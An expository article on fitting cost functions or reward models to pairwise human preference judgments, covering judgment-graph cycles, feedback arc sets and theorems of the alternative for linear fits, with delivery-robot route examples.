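# Fitting a cost function to pairwise human judgments, and when the judgments allow it

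## The problem: from pairwise choices to a cost function

A pairwise judgment records which of two items a person thought was better. Learning a cost function from a list of these judgments means finding a rule that gives every item a number, with lower numbers for better items. Robot engineers use such rules to choose motions, and AI companies use the same idea to train chatbots, but with the sign reversed so that higher numbers are better.

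In *CRED*, for example, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people on a university campus to choose between routes that a delivery robot could take through a street network. Each question showed two routes as arrows on a map, and the participant picked one. The researchers described every route by five numbers: its length, and the distances it covered on paving, grass, asphalt and concrete. They had told participants that the robot should avoid asphalt roads, and that crossing grass might use more energy. These instructions reflected a known set of penalties (1.0 on length, 0.1 on paving, 2.0 on grass, 5.0 on asphalt and 0.1 on concrete, up to a common scale), so the researchers could check what a learning method recovered from the choices.

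Suppose one route runs 6 units over paving and 4 over grass, and another runs 5 over paving and 3 over asphalt. The grassy route costs 10 + 0.6 + 8 = 18.6 and the asphalt route costs 8 + 0.5 + 15 = 23.5, so somebody who follows the instructions picks the grassy one. A robot that counted only length would take the asphalt route, which is 8 units long instead of 10. A single answer in favour of grass therefore rules out the possibility that this person cares only about length, but many other weightings still fit that answer. Outside such an experiment, nobody knows the penalties beforehand, and the task is to recover usable ones from the answers.

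### Why ask for comparisons

A designer can sometimes write the cost function down directly, but not when the goal is a matter of taste. In *Motion Preference Learning*, Kingston and Egerstedt give the example of a marionette with motorised strings that has to convey the emotion of a human movement with a far more limited body. Its success depends on what the audience thinks, which no engineering specification covers.

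People could also demonstrate what they want, but good demonstrations are hard to give. *Learning Preferences* (2022), a thesis on robots that learn from human feedback, attributes this to the difficulty of steering a robot remotely, the number of joints to control, and the limits of human attention. Picking the better of two finished motions is much easier. However, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) point out in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* that a comparison is far less informative than a demonstration, which is why so much work in robotics goes into choosing good pairs to ask about.

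Numerical scores are the more obvious alternative to comparisons, but people use the scale differently. Cohen, Schapire and Singer (1999), in *Learning to Order Things*, observe that comparisons don't require assuming that a rating of 7 means the same thing to every user. They also give an example with no score, in which someone looks at a list of emails and opens the third one first. This choice doesn't show how urgent the message is in absolute terms, but it does show that it belonged above the two the reader skipped. Even one person's scores can drift, because people tend to rate accurately only among things they see at around the same time, a problem psychologists call a batch effect.

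Recent measurements support this. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts, five for each category of painting, score 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. On Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, the rankings from comparisons reached 0.795 and those from scores 0.697. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and gave only 3,750 scores, but comparisons still produced higher agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. In a much smaller study, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight raters how well captions matched images. The raters were on average faster, and agreed more, when they compared than when they scored.

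Pairwise comparison requires many judgments. Fifty paintings make 1,225 pairs, and Zhao and colleagues collected judgments on only about half of them in each category. The comparisons also give only an order in arbitrary units, which can place one landscape above another without indicating whether either is any good. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the scores again to anchor the scale.

### Items, features and fit

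An *item* is whatever people compare, such as a route, a motion, a painting or a chatbot's answer. Its *feature vector* is the list of numbers that describes it, like the five numbers for each route above. A *cost function* takes a feature vector and returns one number, where lower is better. It has adjustable *parameters*. In a linear cost, which is a weighted sum of the features, the parameters are the weights.

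The judgments form a *judgment graph*, with a point for each item and an arrow from the preferred item to the rejected one for each judgment. If people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, all three arrows follow the order A, B, C. If they had instead preferred C to A, the arrows would lead from A through B and C back to A, forming a *cycle*. If two items have no arrow between them, nobody compared them, and people may still prefer one to the other.

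A cost function *fits* the judgments if it gives the preferred item a strictly lower cost in every judged pair. If ties counted as agreement, a function that gave every item the same cost would fit any set of judgments. Economists have to exclude the same trivial solution when they explain what people buy. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) notes that a consumer who is indifferent between all goods could have made any purchases.

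A *reward model* is a learned function $R$ that gives higher scores to better outputs from an AI system. It is a cost function $J$ with the sign reversed, $R = -J$, so requiring the preferred item to have the lower cost is the same as requiring it to have the higher reward. Engineers use whichever form is convenient. In one of their robot tasks, Tung and colleagues learn a reward and then add $-R$ to the cost that a motion planner minimises.

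### The formulation of Kingston and Egerstedt

A compact statement of the whole problem comes from Kingston and Egerstedt's *Comparing Apples and Oranges Through Partial Orders* (2009). Their interest was in robots that learn by imitation. A robot arm differs from a human arm in its joints, its proportions and its dynamics, so it cannot copy a movement exactly, and it is not obvious what copying it well would amount to. Perhaps the hand should trace the same path, perhaps with the same timing, perhaps on a smaller scale, or perhaps all that matters is that the door ends up open. Kingston and Egerstedt proposed to let human observers settle this by saying which of two candidates is more like the original. (In their own test the candidates were apples and the original was an orange.)

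Let $A$ be the set of all possible items, for instance every motion that the robot could make. This set may well be infinite. The experimenters pick a finite part of it, $E$, to show to people, and collect a set $R_E$ of judgments, each of them an ordered pair $(a, b)$ with the preferred item first. Every item in $A$ has a feature vector $\varphi(a)$, whether or not anyone has seen the item. The experimenters also settle on a form for the cost function $J(\rho, \varphi(a))$, such as a weighted sum, and leave the parameters $\rho$ open. They then look for a $\rho$ that meets two conditions:

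1. $J(\rho, \varphi(a)) < J(\rho, \varphi(b))$ for every judgment $(a, b)$ in $R_E$.
2. $\pi(\rho) = 0$, where $\pi$ expresses any further constraint on the parameters.

The inequality is the requirement of fit. The constraint $\pi$ is there partly for housekeeping. Doubling all the weights of a linear cost doubles every cost and changes no comparison, so the scale of the weights is arbitrary until somebody fixes it. For linear costs Kingston and Egerstedt make the weights add up to 1. They also forbid negative weights, which is a more substantial restriction, since it means that more of a feature can never make an item better. (In this linear case they relax the strict inequality and allow ties.)

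All the parameter values that meet both conditions make up the *feasible set*, $\Omega(E)$. When it contains more than one value, something has to decide between them, and Kingston and Egerstedt choose by solving

$$\min_{\rho \in \Omega(E)} \; \min_{i \in E} \; J(\rho, \varphi(i)).$$

They choose the parameters that minimize the lowest cost among the items shown. This is one of several defensible rules.

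Kingston and Egerstedt want to use the fitted cost to find the best item in the whole of $A$, that is, the $a$ that minimises $J(\rho, \varphi(a))$, even if nobody was ever asked about it. They define the cost on features because a function of features applies to any motion that one can measure, while a table of scores for twenty motions would give no score for a twenty-first. Extending the cost to unjudged items is also the method's largest risk. They assume that one item is better than another exactly when its cost is lower, for every pair in $A$, but the judgments can only confirm this for the pairs in $R_E$.

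Kingston and Egerstedt's other large assumption is that the observers' opinions are similar enough to pool their answers and treat the group as a single sorting device. This device takes a pair in any order and returns it with the better item first, always giving the same result for the same pair. They explicitly set aside Condorcet's paradox, in which majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

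This idealised case is a useful place to start because it shows what a cost function can and cannot express even when the judges behave perfectly, but few people who have collected such data would take it literally. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), began from the observation that the same observer gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions. Cohen and colleagues allow cycles in the feedback from the outset. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), which deals with reward models, describes yes-or-no preferences as ambiguous and noisy in practice.

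### Three questions

Several fields arrived at this problem separately. In economics the judgments are purchases. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when another was cheaper reveals a preference for the first. Economists working on the theory of revealed preference, which Dziewulski and colleagues survey, study when some utility function could account for a whole record of such purchases. Psychologists wanted scales for qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. Thurstone gave equations that turn the share of judgments favouring one specimen over another into a distance between them on such a scale. In computer science the problem is called learning to rank, and the items are typically search results.

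A useful way to divide the problem comes from the psychological tradition. In *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and Suppes separate the existence of a numerical representation (whether numbers can reproduce the observed relations at all) from its uniqueness (how much freedom remains in choosing those numbers). Someone who has to commit to a particular kind of cost function faces a third question, which falls between these two.

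At this stage, a cost function can assign any number to each item, regardless of the item's features, so whether one fits the judgments depends only on the judgment graph.

*Does a cost function of the chosen form fit?* Weighted sums of five features are a small family of functions. Possibly none of them agrees with the judgments, even if some other function does. The designer then has to decide whether to change the form, add features or doubt the judgments.

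*Which of the cost functions that fit should one use?* The choice can change which route the delivery robot takes. The preference for the grassy route over the asphalt route fits a grass penalty of 0 as well as it fits the original penalty of 2. Suppose there is also an unjudged route, 9 units long and entirely over grass. Under the original penalties it costs 27 and is the worst of the three. With no penalty on grass it costs 9, against 10.6 and 23.5 for the other two, so the robot takes it.

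## Cycles: when any cost function can fit

If there are finitely many items and each can have any cost, some choice of costs fits the judgments if and only if the judgment graph has no cycle. Kingston and Egerstedt assume the graph is acyclic because no parameters could satisfy their strict inequalities if it had a cycle.

To see why a cycle is fatal, take the judgments A over B, B over C and C over A. A cost function that fits them has to satisfy

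$$J(A) - J(B) < 0, \quad J(B) - J(C) < 0, \quad J(C) - J(A) < 0.$$

The left-hand sides add up to zero because every cost cancels, which leaves 0 < 0. The same happens around a cycle of any length. The shortest cycle between different items has two arrows and arises when someone prefers A to B on one occasion and B to A on another.

Now suppose the graph has no cycle. Then some item has no arrow pointing at it, so it never lost a comparison. To find one, start at any item, step back to an item that beat it, and repeat. The walk can't revisit an item, since that would make a cycle. With finitely many items it must therefore stop, and it can only stop at an unbeaten item. Give this item cost 1 and remove it and its arrows from the graph. Removing items can't create a cycle, so the remaining graph also has an unbeaten item, which gets cost 2. Continue until no items remain. A rejected item can't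 be removed before the item that beat it, so in every judgment the preferred item has the lower cost.

Computer scientists call an order in which every arrow points forward a topological order. An acyclic graph often has several, and Tatti (2019) notes in *A practical algorithm for discovering hierarchy in weighted networks* that they all fit the graph equally well.

### An example with five items

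Suppose people judge five delivery routes and prefer A to C, B to C, C to D, and B to E. No route beat A or B, so either can go first. Once A and then B are removed, C and E are unbeaten. Removing C, D and E in that order gives routes A to E the costs 1 to 5.

Other choices along the way would have given other rankings. Of the 120 possible rankings of five items, seven fit:

ABCDE, ABCED, ABECD, BACDE, BACED, BAECD, BEACD.

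Route B comes first in four of the rankings and A in three, while E ranges from second place to last place. The judgments settle six of the ten pairs, four directly and two (A over D and B over D) through C. They leave open how A compares with B, and how E compares with A, C and D. Infinitely many cost functions fit each ranking, because changing the last cost from 5 to 500 alters no comparison.

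Tatti suggests a way to pick one solution without inventing an order nobody expressed. It places every item as high as the judgments allow, and items may share a level if no judgment separates them. Here A and B share the top level, C and E share the second, and D is alone on the third. Only one solution has this form, and no other solution uses fewer levels.

Exactly one ranking fits the judgments only if they include every pair of neighbours in that ranking. For five items, four judgments can be enough if they cover the four pairs of neighbours. If people have compared all the pairs and their judgments contain no cycle, exactly one ranking fits.

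Even when the comparisons don't settle the full ranking, the graph limits which items can be best. Here, only A or B can have the lowest cost. Kingston and Egerstedt use this to shorten their calculation. Their rule minimises the lowest cost among the items shown, which ordinarily requires solving one optimisation problem per item. They solve the problem only for items that won at least one comparison and lost none.

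Suppose someone now adds the judgment that D is better than B. This creates a cycle (B over C, C over D, D over B), so none of the 120 rankings fits all the judgments any more, even though the judgments about A and E haven't changed.

### When the cost depends only on features

A cost that is a function of features gives the same cost to any two items with the same feature vector. We can therefore merge all the items that share a feature vector into one point, keeping all the arrows. Some function of the features fits if and only if the merged graph has no cycle, where an arrow from a point to itself counts as a cycle.

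The earlier proof applies to the merged points, because choosing a function of the features means choosing one number for each distinct feature vector. No cost function can fit an arrow from a point to itself, since that would require $J(x) < J(x)$. Feature vectors that belong to no judged item can have any cost.

Merging can create a contradiction that the judges did not make. Suppose the only features are the delivery robot's five, length and the distance on each surface. Routes P and Q both run 10 units over paving, but Q includes a flight of steps. Route R runs 12 units over paving with no steps. Somebody who knows that the robot has wheels prefers P to R, because P is shorter, and R to Q, because the robot can't climb steps. These judgments are consistent with the order P, R, Q. But P and Q have the same five feature values, so they merge into one point that is judged both better and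 worse than R. No function of those five features can fit both judgments. A sixth feature that counts steps would separate P from Q and remove the cycle.

Comparing the two graphs therefore helps locate the fault. If only the merged graph has a cycle, the features are too coarse, and fitting a cost function requires either a better description of the items or a coarser set of judgments. If the original graph already has a cycle, no additional feature of the items will remove it.

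The one exception is when the experimenter has defined the items too coarsely. A person might prefer a path through a park by day and the lit street beside it at night. These answers form a cycle of two arrows if an item is just a route, but not if an item is a route at a time of day, because they then concern different pairs. The same problem arises with chatbots, where a one-word answer can be ideal for one question and useless for another. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) therefore defines an item as a prompt together with a response. It also assumes that every item has its own feature vector, in which case merging changes nothing.

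This assumption nearly always holds when features are finely measured, so the condition is weaker than it looks. If the researchers had measured P as 10.00 units long and Q as 10.01, the two would not merge, and some function would fit the judgments by giving the length 10.01 a far higher cost than 10.00. That fit would be no reason to trust the function on a third route. The absence of a cycle in the merged graph shows only that at least one function of the features fits the judgments, and that function may be absurd.

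### Ties

People sometimes answer that two items are equally good. If a tie between a and b means $J(a) = J(b)$, it can be drawn as two weak arrows, one in each direction, which require only that the cost does not fall along the arrow. A cycle made up entirely of ties still allows a fit, since all its items can have the same cost. A cycle with at least one strict judgment rules out every cost function, because adding up the inequalities again gives 0 < 0. Nothing else prevents a fit, because merging the tied items, as with items that have identical features, leaves a graph of strict judgments to which the theorem applies.

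In the five-route example, A and D cannot tie, because A beats C and C beats D. A and E could tie, which would put E above C and A below B, and reduce the seven rankings to one: B, then A and E together, then C, then D.

Often, though, "equally good" means only that the person couldn't tell the difference. Someone who doesn't notice length differences below 0.3 units will call routes of 10.0 and 10.2 units equal, and also routes of 10.2 and 10.4, but will prefer 10.0 to 10.4. If ties mean equal costs, these sensible answers form a cycle that no cost function can fit. The solution is to treat a tie as a cost difference of at most some threshold, and a strict preference as a larger one. Using length as the cost then fits all three answers.

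When Kingston and Egerstedt relax their inequalities for linear costs, they let two items have the same cost even if the judgments record no tie. A cycle then no longer rules out a solution, but it forces all the items on it to have the same cost, so a program that solves the relaxed problem may return an answer without any sign that the judgments conflict. Nasipuri and colleagues avoid this by requiring the preferred item's reward to be higher by at least a fixed positive amount.

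### Infinite sets of items

Numbering the items one after another, as in the proof, works for a finite set. The absence of cycles is still enough for an infinite set whose items can be labeled 1, 2, 3 and so on, because there is always room for another number between two costs already assigned. For larger sets, the absence of cycles does not guarantee that a cost function can fit.

The standard counterexample is lexicographic preference, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. Suppose a safety officer compares routes by their risk to pedestrians, $x$, and considers their length, $y$, only if the risks are exactly equal. Both $x$ and $y$ can be any real number from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The officer can rank any two routes and never produces a cycle, but no real-valued cost represents these preferences. For every level of risk $x$, the route $(x, 0)$ would need a lower cost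 than $(x, 1)$, leaving a gap between the two costs. The gaps for different levels of risk cannot overlap, because the officer prefers every route at the lower risk to every route at the higher one. Each gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as real numbers between 0 and 1, which is impossible.

This never matters for a finite set of judgments, but it does matter for the assumption that one cost function describes preferences over every motion a robot could make. That assumption requires more than consistency. In practice, rounding removes the difficulty. If the officer measures risk and length only to the nearest hundredth, the cost $101x + y$ gives exactly the lexicographic order, because the smallest difference in risk adds 1.01 to the cost and the largest difference in length adds only 1.

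### Finding cycles and dropping implied judgments

The construction in the proof is also a fast test for cycles. A program keeps a count, for each item, of the arrows that still point at it, and a list of the items whose count is zero. It repeatedly takes an item off the list, gives it the next number, and subtracts one from the count of every item which that item beat. The program handles each item and each arrow once, so its running time is proportional to the number of items plus the number of judgments. If the list runs out while items remain, each remaining item lost to another remaining item, so following the arrows backwards among them eventually leads round a cycle.

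Knowing where all the cycles are is often useful. Two items belong to the same group if a chain of judgments leads from each to the other. Every cycle lies inside one such group, which graph theorists call a strongly connected component. After the added judgment of D over B, the five routes split into A alone, the group of B, C and D, and E alone. Tatti ranks each group separately and then puts the groups in order. This doesn't make the ranking worse, because all the arrows between groups can point forward.

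An acyclic graph may contain more judgments than a fitting program needs. In an example by Kingston and Egerstedt with four items, people prefer item 2 to item 3, item 3 to item 4, and item 2 to item 4. The first two judgments require $J_2 < J_3$ and $J_3 < J_4$, which imply $J_2 < J_4$, so the program can ignore the third. Dropping every judgment that follows from others gives the *transitive reduction*, the smallest graph in which chains of arrows connect the same items as before. An acyclic graph has only one. A complete and consistent comparison of 50 items has 1,225 judgments, and 49 of them imply the rest.

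The reduction doesn't change which costs fit, but it discards evidence. A person's direct preference for item 2 over item 4 confirms something that might have been false, so a method that allows for mistakes should keep that answer.

Computing the transitive reduction of $n$ items takes about as long as multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices. Kingston and Egerstedt quote the bound from Strassen's multiplication method, which needs on the order of $n^{2.81}$ steps. OpenAI proved in 2026 that the exponent is at most 9/4, and Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, constructed an explicit method whose exponent can be made as close to 9/4 as one likes. These bounds leave out constant factors. With few judgments per item, it is simpler to follow the arrows from each item in turn.

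### Removing the fewest judgments

When the graph has cycles, an obvious fix is to discard judgments until it has none. A set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles is called a *feedback arc set*. Finding the smallest one is equivalent to finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest judgments. Removing the arrows that contradict a ranking leaves no cycles, and once there are no cycles, one can rank the items so that every remaining arrow agrees with the ranking. In *Tournament Ranking* by Song, Yang and Zang (2026), the items are players, and the aim is a ranking with the fewest upsets, meaning wins by the lower-ranked player.

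Finding a cycle is easy, but finding the smallest feedback arc set is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for many other problems for which none is known. The usual argument, which Karp published in 1972 and *A Compendium of Subset Search Problems and Reductions* (2025) restates in modified form, starts with a town that must place as few guards as possible at its junctions so that every street has a guard at one end or the other. For each junction $v$, create two items, $v_0$ and $v_1$, and the judgment $v_0$ over $v_1$. For each street between $u$ and $v$, add the judgments $u_1$ over $v_0$ and $v_1$ over $u_0$. Every street then produces a cycle from $u_0$ through $u_1$, $v_0$ and $v_1$ back to $u_0$. Discarding $v_0$ over $v_1$ breaks all the cycles that pass through $v$, just as a guard at $v$ covers all its streets. Discarding a street judgment such as $u_1$ over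 $v_0$ never achieves more, because any cycle that uses it must continue from $v_0$ to $v_1$. The smallest number of judgments to discard therefore equals the smallest number of guards, which is NP-hard to find.

Approximate answers are hard to guarantee too. Tatti wrote in 2019 that nobody knew a fast method that always stays within a constant multiple of the minimum. A result in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) rules one out unless every NP-hard problem of this kind has a fast solution. The result is about removing items instead of judgments, but splitting each item into two, as in Karp's argument, turns one problem into the other. The best guarantee that Song and colleagues report for general graphs is a multiple that grows slowly with the number of items $n$, in proportion to $\log n \log\log n$.

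One can also count the judgments a ranking agrees with. For any ranking, either it or its reverse agrees with at least half of the judgments. Austrin, Manokaran and Wenner (2013), in *On the NP-Hardness of Approximating Ordering Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 14/15 of the largest possible number. The Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about approximation, was already known to lower this limit to one half if true. OpenAI has now proved the conjecture, with a computer-checked certificate, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse*. In the worst case, then, no fast method can guarantee a fixed improvement on the better of an arbitrary ranking and its reverse, unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions.

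Actual judgments may be much easier to handle than the worst case. If the cycles lie in a few small groups, a computer can try all the possibilities in each. The problem is also easier when people have judged every pair once. Minimising the number of discarded judgments is still NP-hard then, but Song and colleagues cite a method by Mathieu and Schudy that gets within any chosen percentage of the minimum in polynomial time.

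Nasipuri and colleagues use a much simpler rule when every pair has been compared. They sort the items by number of comparisons lost, fewest first, and discard every judgment that contradicts this order. The rule never discards more than five times the minimum number of judgments. Suppose people compare all ten pairs of five routes and follow alphabetical order, except that they prefer E to A. Routes A and B have then each lost once, C twice, and D and E three times each. If ties go in alphabetical order, the rule discards only E over A, which is the minimum. If ties go in reverse alphabetical order, the ranking is B, A, C, E, D, and the rule discards three judgments.

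If the graph contains $k$ cycles that share no judgments, any repair must discard at least $k$ judgments, so a repair that discards exactly $k$ is as small as possible. In this example, A over B, B over E and E over A form a cycle, so discarding one judgment is optimal. Song and colleagues note that this check always works when every pair among five items is compared. In larger sets, the minimum repair can exceed the largest number of such cycles.

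The difficulty comes from counting every contradicted judgment equally. Tatti instead gives a judgment a larger penalty the further the ranking places the preferred item below the other: 1 if the two items share a level, 2 if the preferred item is one level below, and so on. Network researchers call the sum of these penalties agony, and an algorithm can minimise it exactly in polynomial time. The resulting ranking can differ from the one that contradicts the fewest judgments, because several slight violations may add up to a smaller penalty than one severe violation.

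Even a smallest feedback arc set does not identify which judgment was mistaken. In the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, discarding any one judgment is enough, but which one is discarded determines whether A, B or C comes out best. Choosing between them requires further information, such as how many people gave each answer. When the majority preferences of several annotators form a cycle, Nasipuri and colleagues discard only judgments on which the annotators disagreed. This is always possible if each annotator gave a consistent ranking, because the unanimous judgments then agree with all of those rankings and cannot form a cycle by themselves.

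## Testing whether a linear cost fits

If the judgment graph is acyclic, some assignment of costs fits the judgments, but a weighted sum of the features may not. Suppose again that a person prefers the path through the park by day and the lit street beside it at night. Let the first feature be 1 at night and 0 by day, and the second 1 for the street and 0 for the park. The judgments are (0, 0) over (0, 1) and (1, 1) over (1, 0). They concern four different items, so the graph is two separate arrows and has no cycle. Under a linear cost with weights $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, the street's cost minus the park's is $\rho_2$ both by day and at night. The daytime judgment requires $\rho_2 > 0$ and the night-time judgment requires $\rho_2 < 0$, so no linear cost fits both.

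For a judgment of $a$ over $b$, the difference vector is $v = \varphi(b) - \varphi(a)$, the features of the rejected item minus those of the preferred one. Under a linear cost,

$$J(b) - J(a) = \rho \cdot \varphi(b) - \rho \cdot \varphi(a) = \rho \cdot v,$$

where the dot means multiplying matching components and adding the results. The cost fits if $\rho \cdot v$ is positive for every judgment. In the example the difference vectors are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their first component is zero because the two routes in each pair share the same time of day, and a linear cost can make no use of a feature on which both items agree.

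### Gordan's theorem

The mathematician Paul Gordan settled in 1873 when such weights exist. Border (2020), in *Inequalities and alternatives*, states the result as a choice between two possibilities. For difference vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$, exactly one of these is true:

1. Some weights $\rho$ give $\rho \cdot v_i > 0$ for every $i$.
2. Some multipliers $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_m$, none of them negative and not all of them zero, give $\mu_1 v_1 + \dots + \mu_m v_m = 0$.

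A linear cost fits if and only if the difference vectors cannot be combined to give zero using non-negative multipliers, at least one of which is positive.

They cannot both be true. If they were, multiplying each score $\rho \cdot v_i$ by $\mu_i$ and adding the results would give a positive total, but that total is $\rho \cdot (\mu_1 v_1 + \dots + \mu_m v_m) = \rho \cdot 0 = 0$.

Showing that one of them must be true takes more work. If some weighted average of the difference vectors is zero, its weights are the multipliers we want. Otherwise, one of the weighted averages lies closest to the origin, and it can serve as $\rho$. If some difference vector $v_i$ had $\rho \cdot v_i \le 0$, a small step from $\rho$ towards $v_i$ would lead closer to the origin. The point reached would still be a weighted average, which contradicts the choice of $\rho$, so every score $\rho \cdot v_i$ is positive.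 Geometrically, a linear cost fits when all the difference vectors lie strictly on one side of some line through the origin (with two features) or some plane through the origin (with three).

The difference vectors around a cycle add up to zero with every multiplier equal to 1, whatever the features are. If A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A, each item is preferred once and rejected once, so its features cancel. Contradictions without a cycle depend on the features, and adding a feature can remove them.

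Measurements written as decimals are rational numbers, and for those Border gives a version of the theorem in which the multipliers are whole numbers. A contradiction is then a list of judgments, perhaps with repeats, in which the preferred items and the rejected items have the same total of every feature. In the park example, both totals are (1, 1). Any linear cost must give the two groups the same total cost, but the judgments require the preferred group to cost less. A new feature can remove this contradiction only if its total differs between the two groups, so the list also helps in choosing which features to add.

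A judgment that two items are equal adds an equation, $\rho \cdot v = 0$, instead of an inequality. *A Unified Theorem of the Alternative for Linear Inequalities* (Ball, 2023) combines 60 theorems of this kind into one that covers mixtures of equations and inequalities. The multiplier of a tie may have either sign, but a contradiction must include at least one strict judgment with a positive multiplier.

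### A contradiction among three judgments

Suppose the two features are the distances that a route covers on grass and on gravel, and somebody makes these judgments:

| Preferred route | Rejected route | Difference vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of gravel | 2 units of grass | (2, −1) |
| 1 unit of grass | 2 units of gravel | (−1, 2) |
| 2 units of each | 1 unit of each | (−1, −1) |

Any two of them have a linear fit. Weights of (1, 1) fit the first two, (0, −1) fits the first and third, and (−1, 0) fits the last two. But the three vectors add up to zero, so their scores add up to zero under any weights and can't all be positive.

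The contradiction also follows from eliminating one weight at a time, which is how Ball proves the theorem. The first judgment requires $\rho_1 > \rho_2/2$, the second $\rho_1 < 2\rho_2$ and the third $\rho_1 < -\rho_2$. A suitable $\rho_1$ exists only if the lower bound is below both upper bounds. But $\rho_2/2 < 2\rho_2$ only if $\rho_2$ is positive, and $\rho_2/2 < -\rho_2$ only if it is negative. This method, called Fourier–Motzkin elimination, suits only small examples. If 50 judgments bound a weight from below and 50 from above, eliminating it leaves 2,500 inequalities, and a second elimination can leave more than 1.5 million.

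We can't tell from the algebra which judgment is wrong. The third looks suspect because it favours a longer trip on both surfaces. But if we drop the second instead, a linear cost still fits, and that cost describes someone who likes gravel and doesn't care about grass.

A program that checked these judgments two at a time would find no fault. With $q$ features, it would have to check sets of up to $q + 1$, but never larger ones. Suppose a contradiction uses $k$ difference vectors, all with positive multipliers $\mu_i$, and $k$ is at least $q + 2$. Then there are other numbers $\lambda_i$, not all zero, with

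$$\lambda_1 v_1 + \dots + \lambda_k v_k = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k = 0,$$

because these are only $q + 1$ equations in at least $q + 2$ unknowns. Some of the $\lambda_i$ are positive. Now subtract a growing multiple of each $\lambda_i$ from the corresponding $\mu_i$ until the first multiplier reaches zero. The vectors still combine to zero, and the multipliers still have the same positive total, so this is a contradiction with at least one judgment fewer. One can repeat the step until at most $q + 1$ judgments remain.

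If no linear cost fits thousands of judgments about the delivery robot's routes, and each route has five features, then some set of six or fewer of those judgments already conflicts. If the length is just the sum of the distances on the four surfaces, as in the earlier examples, only four features vary independently, and the set needs at most five judgments. A designer can read through a set that small and ask what the person might have meant.

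The multipliers need not be equal. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) describes seven items, each with three features. Six lie one unit from the origin along the axes, at points such as (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), and the seventh is at (¼, ¼, ¼). Each of three voters has a linear reward that puts the seventh item second, behind (1, 0, 0) for one voter, (0, 1, 0) for another and (0, 0, 1) for the last. A majority prefers the seventh item to each of the others, and the majority preferences form a ranking with no cycle.

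No linear reward, and so no linear cost, produces that ranking. Ge and colleagues argue that the seventh item's reward is a quarter of the sum of the weights, which is always less than the largest absolute weight, and that one of the other six items has a reward equal to that largest absolute weight. Gordan's theorem gives the same result from four judgments, the most ever needed with three features. If the seventh item's win over (1, 0, 0) is counted three times, its wins over (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) twice each, and its win over (−1, 0, 0) once, then the eight copies of the preferred item add up to (2, 2, 2), and so do the eight rejected items. Pooling alone causes the contradiction here, because each voter's own ranking has a linear fit.

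### The contradiction as a flow

Nasipuri and colleagues give the multipliers a reading on the judgment graph. Imagine sending $\mu_i$ units of some fluid along the arrow of judgment $i$, from the preferred item to the rejected one. Let $\nu_a$ be the net flow at item $a$, the amount that leaves it minus the amount that arrives. Collecting the terms that belong to each item turns the condition $\sum_i \mu_i v_i = 0$ into

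$$\sum_a \nu_a \, \varphi(a) = 0.$$

They call a non-zero flow with this property *feature-balanced*, and a linear reward fits exactly when no such flow exists.

One unit of flow can circulate around a cycle. As much arrives at each item as leaves it, so every $\nu_a$ is zero and the sum is zero whatever the features are. In an acyclic graph, a flow must start at one item and end at another, so some items have a non-zero net flow, and whether their terms cancel depends on the features. In the park example, one unit flows from (0, 0) to (0, 1) and another from (1, 1) to (1, 0), so the sum is (0, 0) − (0, 1) + (1, 1) − (1, 0), which is zero.

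Nasipuri and colleagues also prove that in an acyclic graph a balanced flow needs at least $q + 2$ items with a non-zero net flow, if the items are in general position. With two features, this means that no three items lie on a line, and with three features, also that no four lie in a plane. Any acyclic judgments about $q + 1$ or fewer such items therefore have a linear fit. This is because $q$ weights and a constant can give $q + 1$ items any costs, and the constant cancels in every comparison.

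This affects how much evidence a fit provides. In Kingston and Egerstedt's test, thirteen people compared photographs of nine apples, each described by fifteen measurements such as hue, width and stem length. Unless the measurements of the nine apples happened to be linearly related, positive or negative weights could have fitted any acyclic set of answers, even one given at random. Only the further restrictions on the weights could have prevented a fit to such answers.

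### Weights that may not be negative

Excluding negative weights can make a strict fit impossible. Once they are excluded, Kingston and Egerstedt's rule that the weights add up to 1 only fixes the scale, so it can't prevent a strict fit. Suppose someone prefers 2 units of gravel to 1 of grass, and 2 units of grass to 1 of gravel. With grass as the first coordinate, the difference vectors are (1, −2) and (−2, 1). Weights of (−1, −1) fit both judgments, and would describe a person who enjoys a long trip. With non-negative weights, the first judgment needs $\rho_1 > 2\rho_2$ and the second needs $\rho_2 > 2\rho_1$, which can't both hold.

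Under the changed condition, non-negative weights fit if and only if no combination of the difference vectors with non-negative multipliers, at least one of them positive, has every component at most zero. Border calls this Ville's alternative, after Jean Ville. In the example, the two vectors add up to (−1, −1), so no non-negative weights fit. Weights that fit would give both vectors positive scores, and therefore their sum too, but non-negative weights can only give (−1, −1) a score of zero or less.

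The inequality that distinguishes the two theorems comes from requiring $\rho_j \ge 0$. This requirement is like an extra judgment whose difference vector has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, except that it allows a tie. A contradiction can use enough of these extra judgments to raise any negative component to zero, so the combination of real judgments no longer has to equal zero by itself.

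The restriction also lowers the maximum number of judgments needed to show a contradiction. Each judgment confines the weights to a convex region, and by Helly's theorem a finite number of convex regions in $n$ dimensions share a point whenever every $n + 1$ of them do. Weights that add up to 1 vary in only $q - 1$ dimensions, so if the judgments contradict each other, some set of at most $q$ of them already does. The limit is $q + 1$ when the weights can have either sign.

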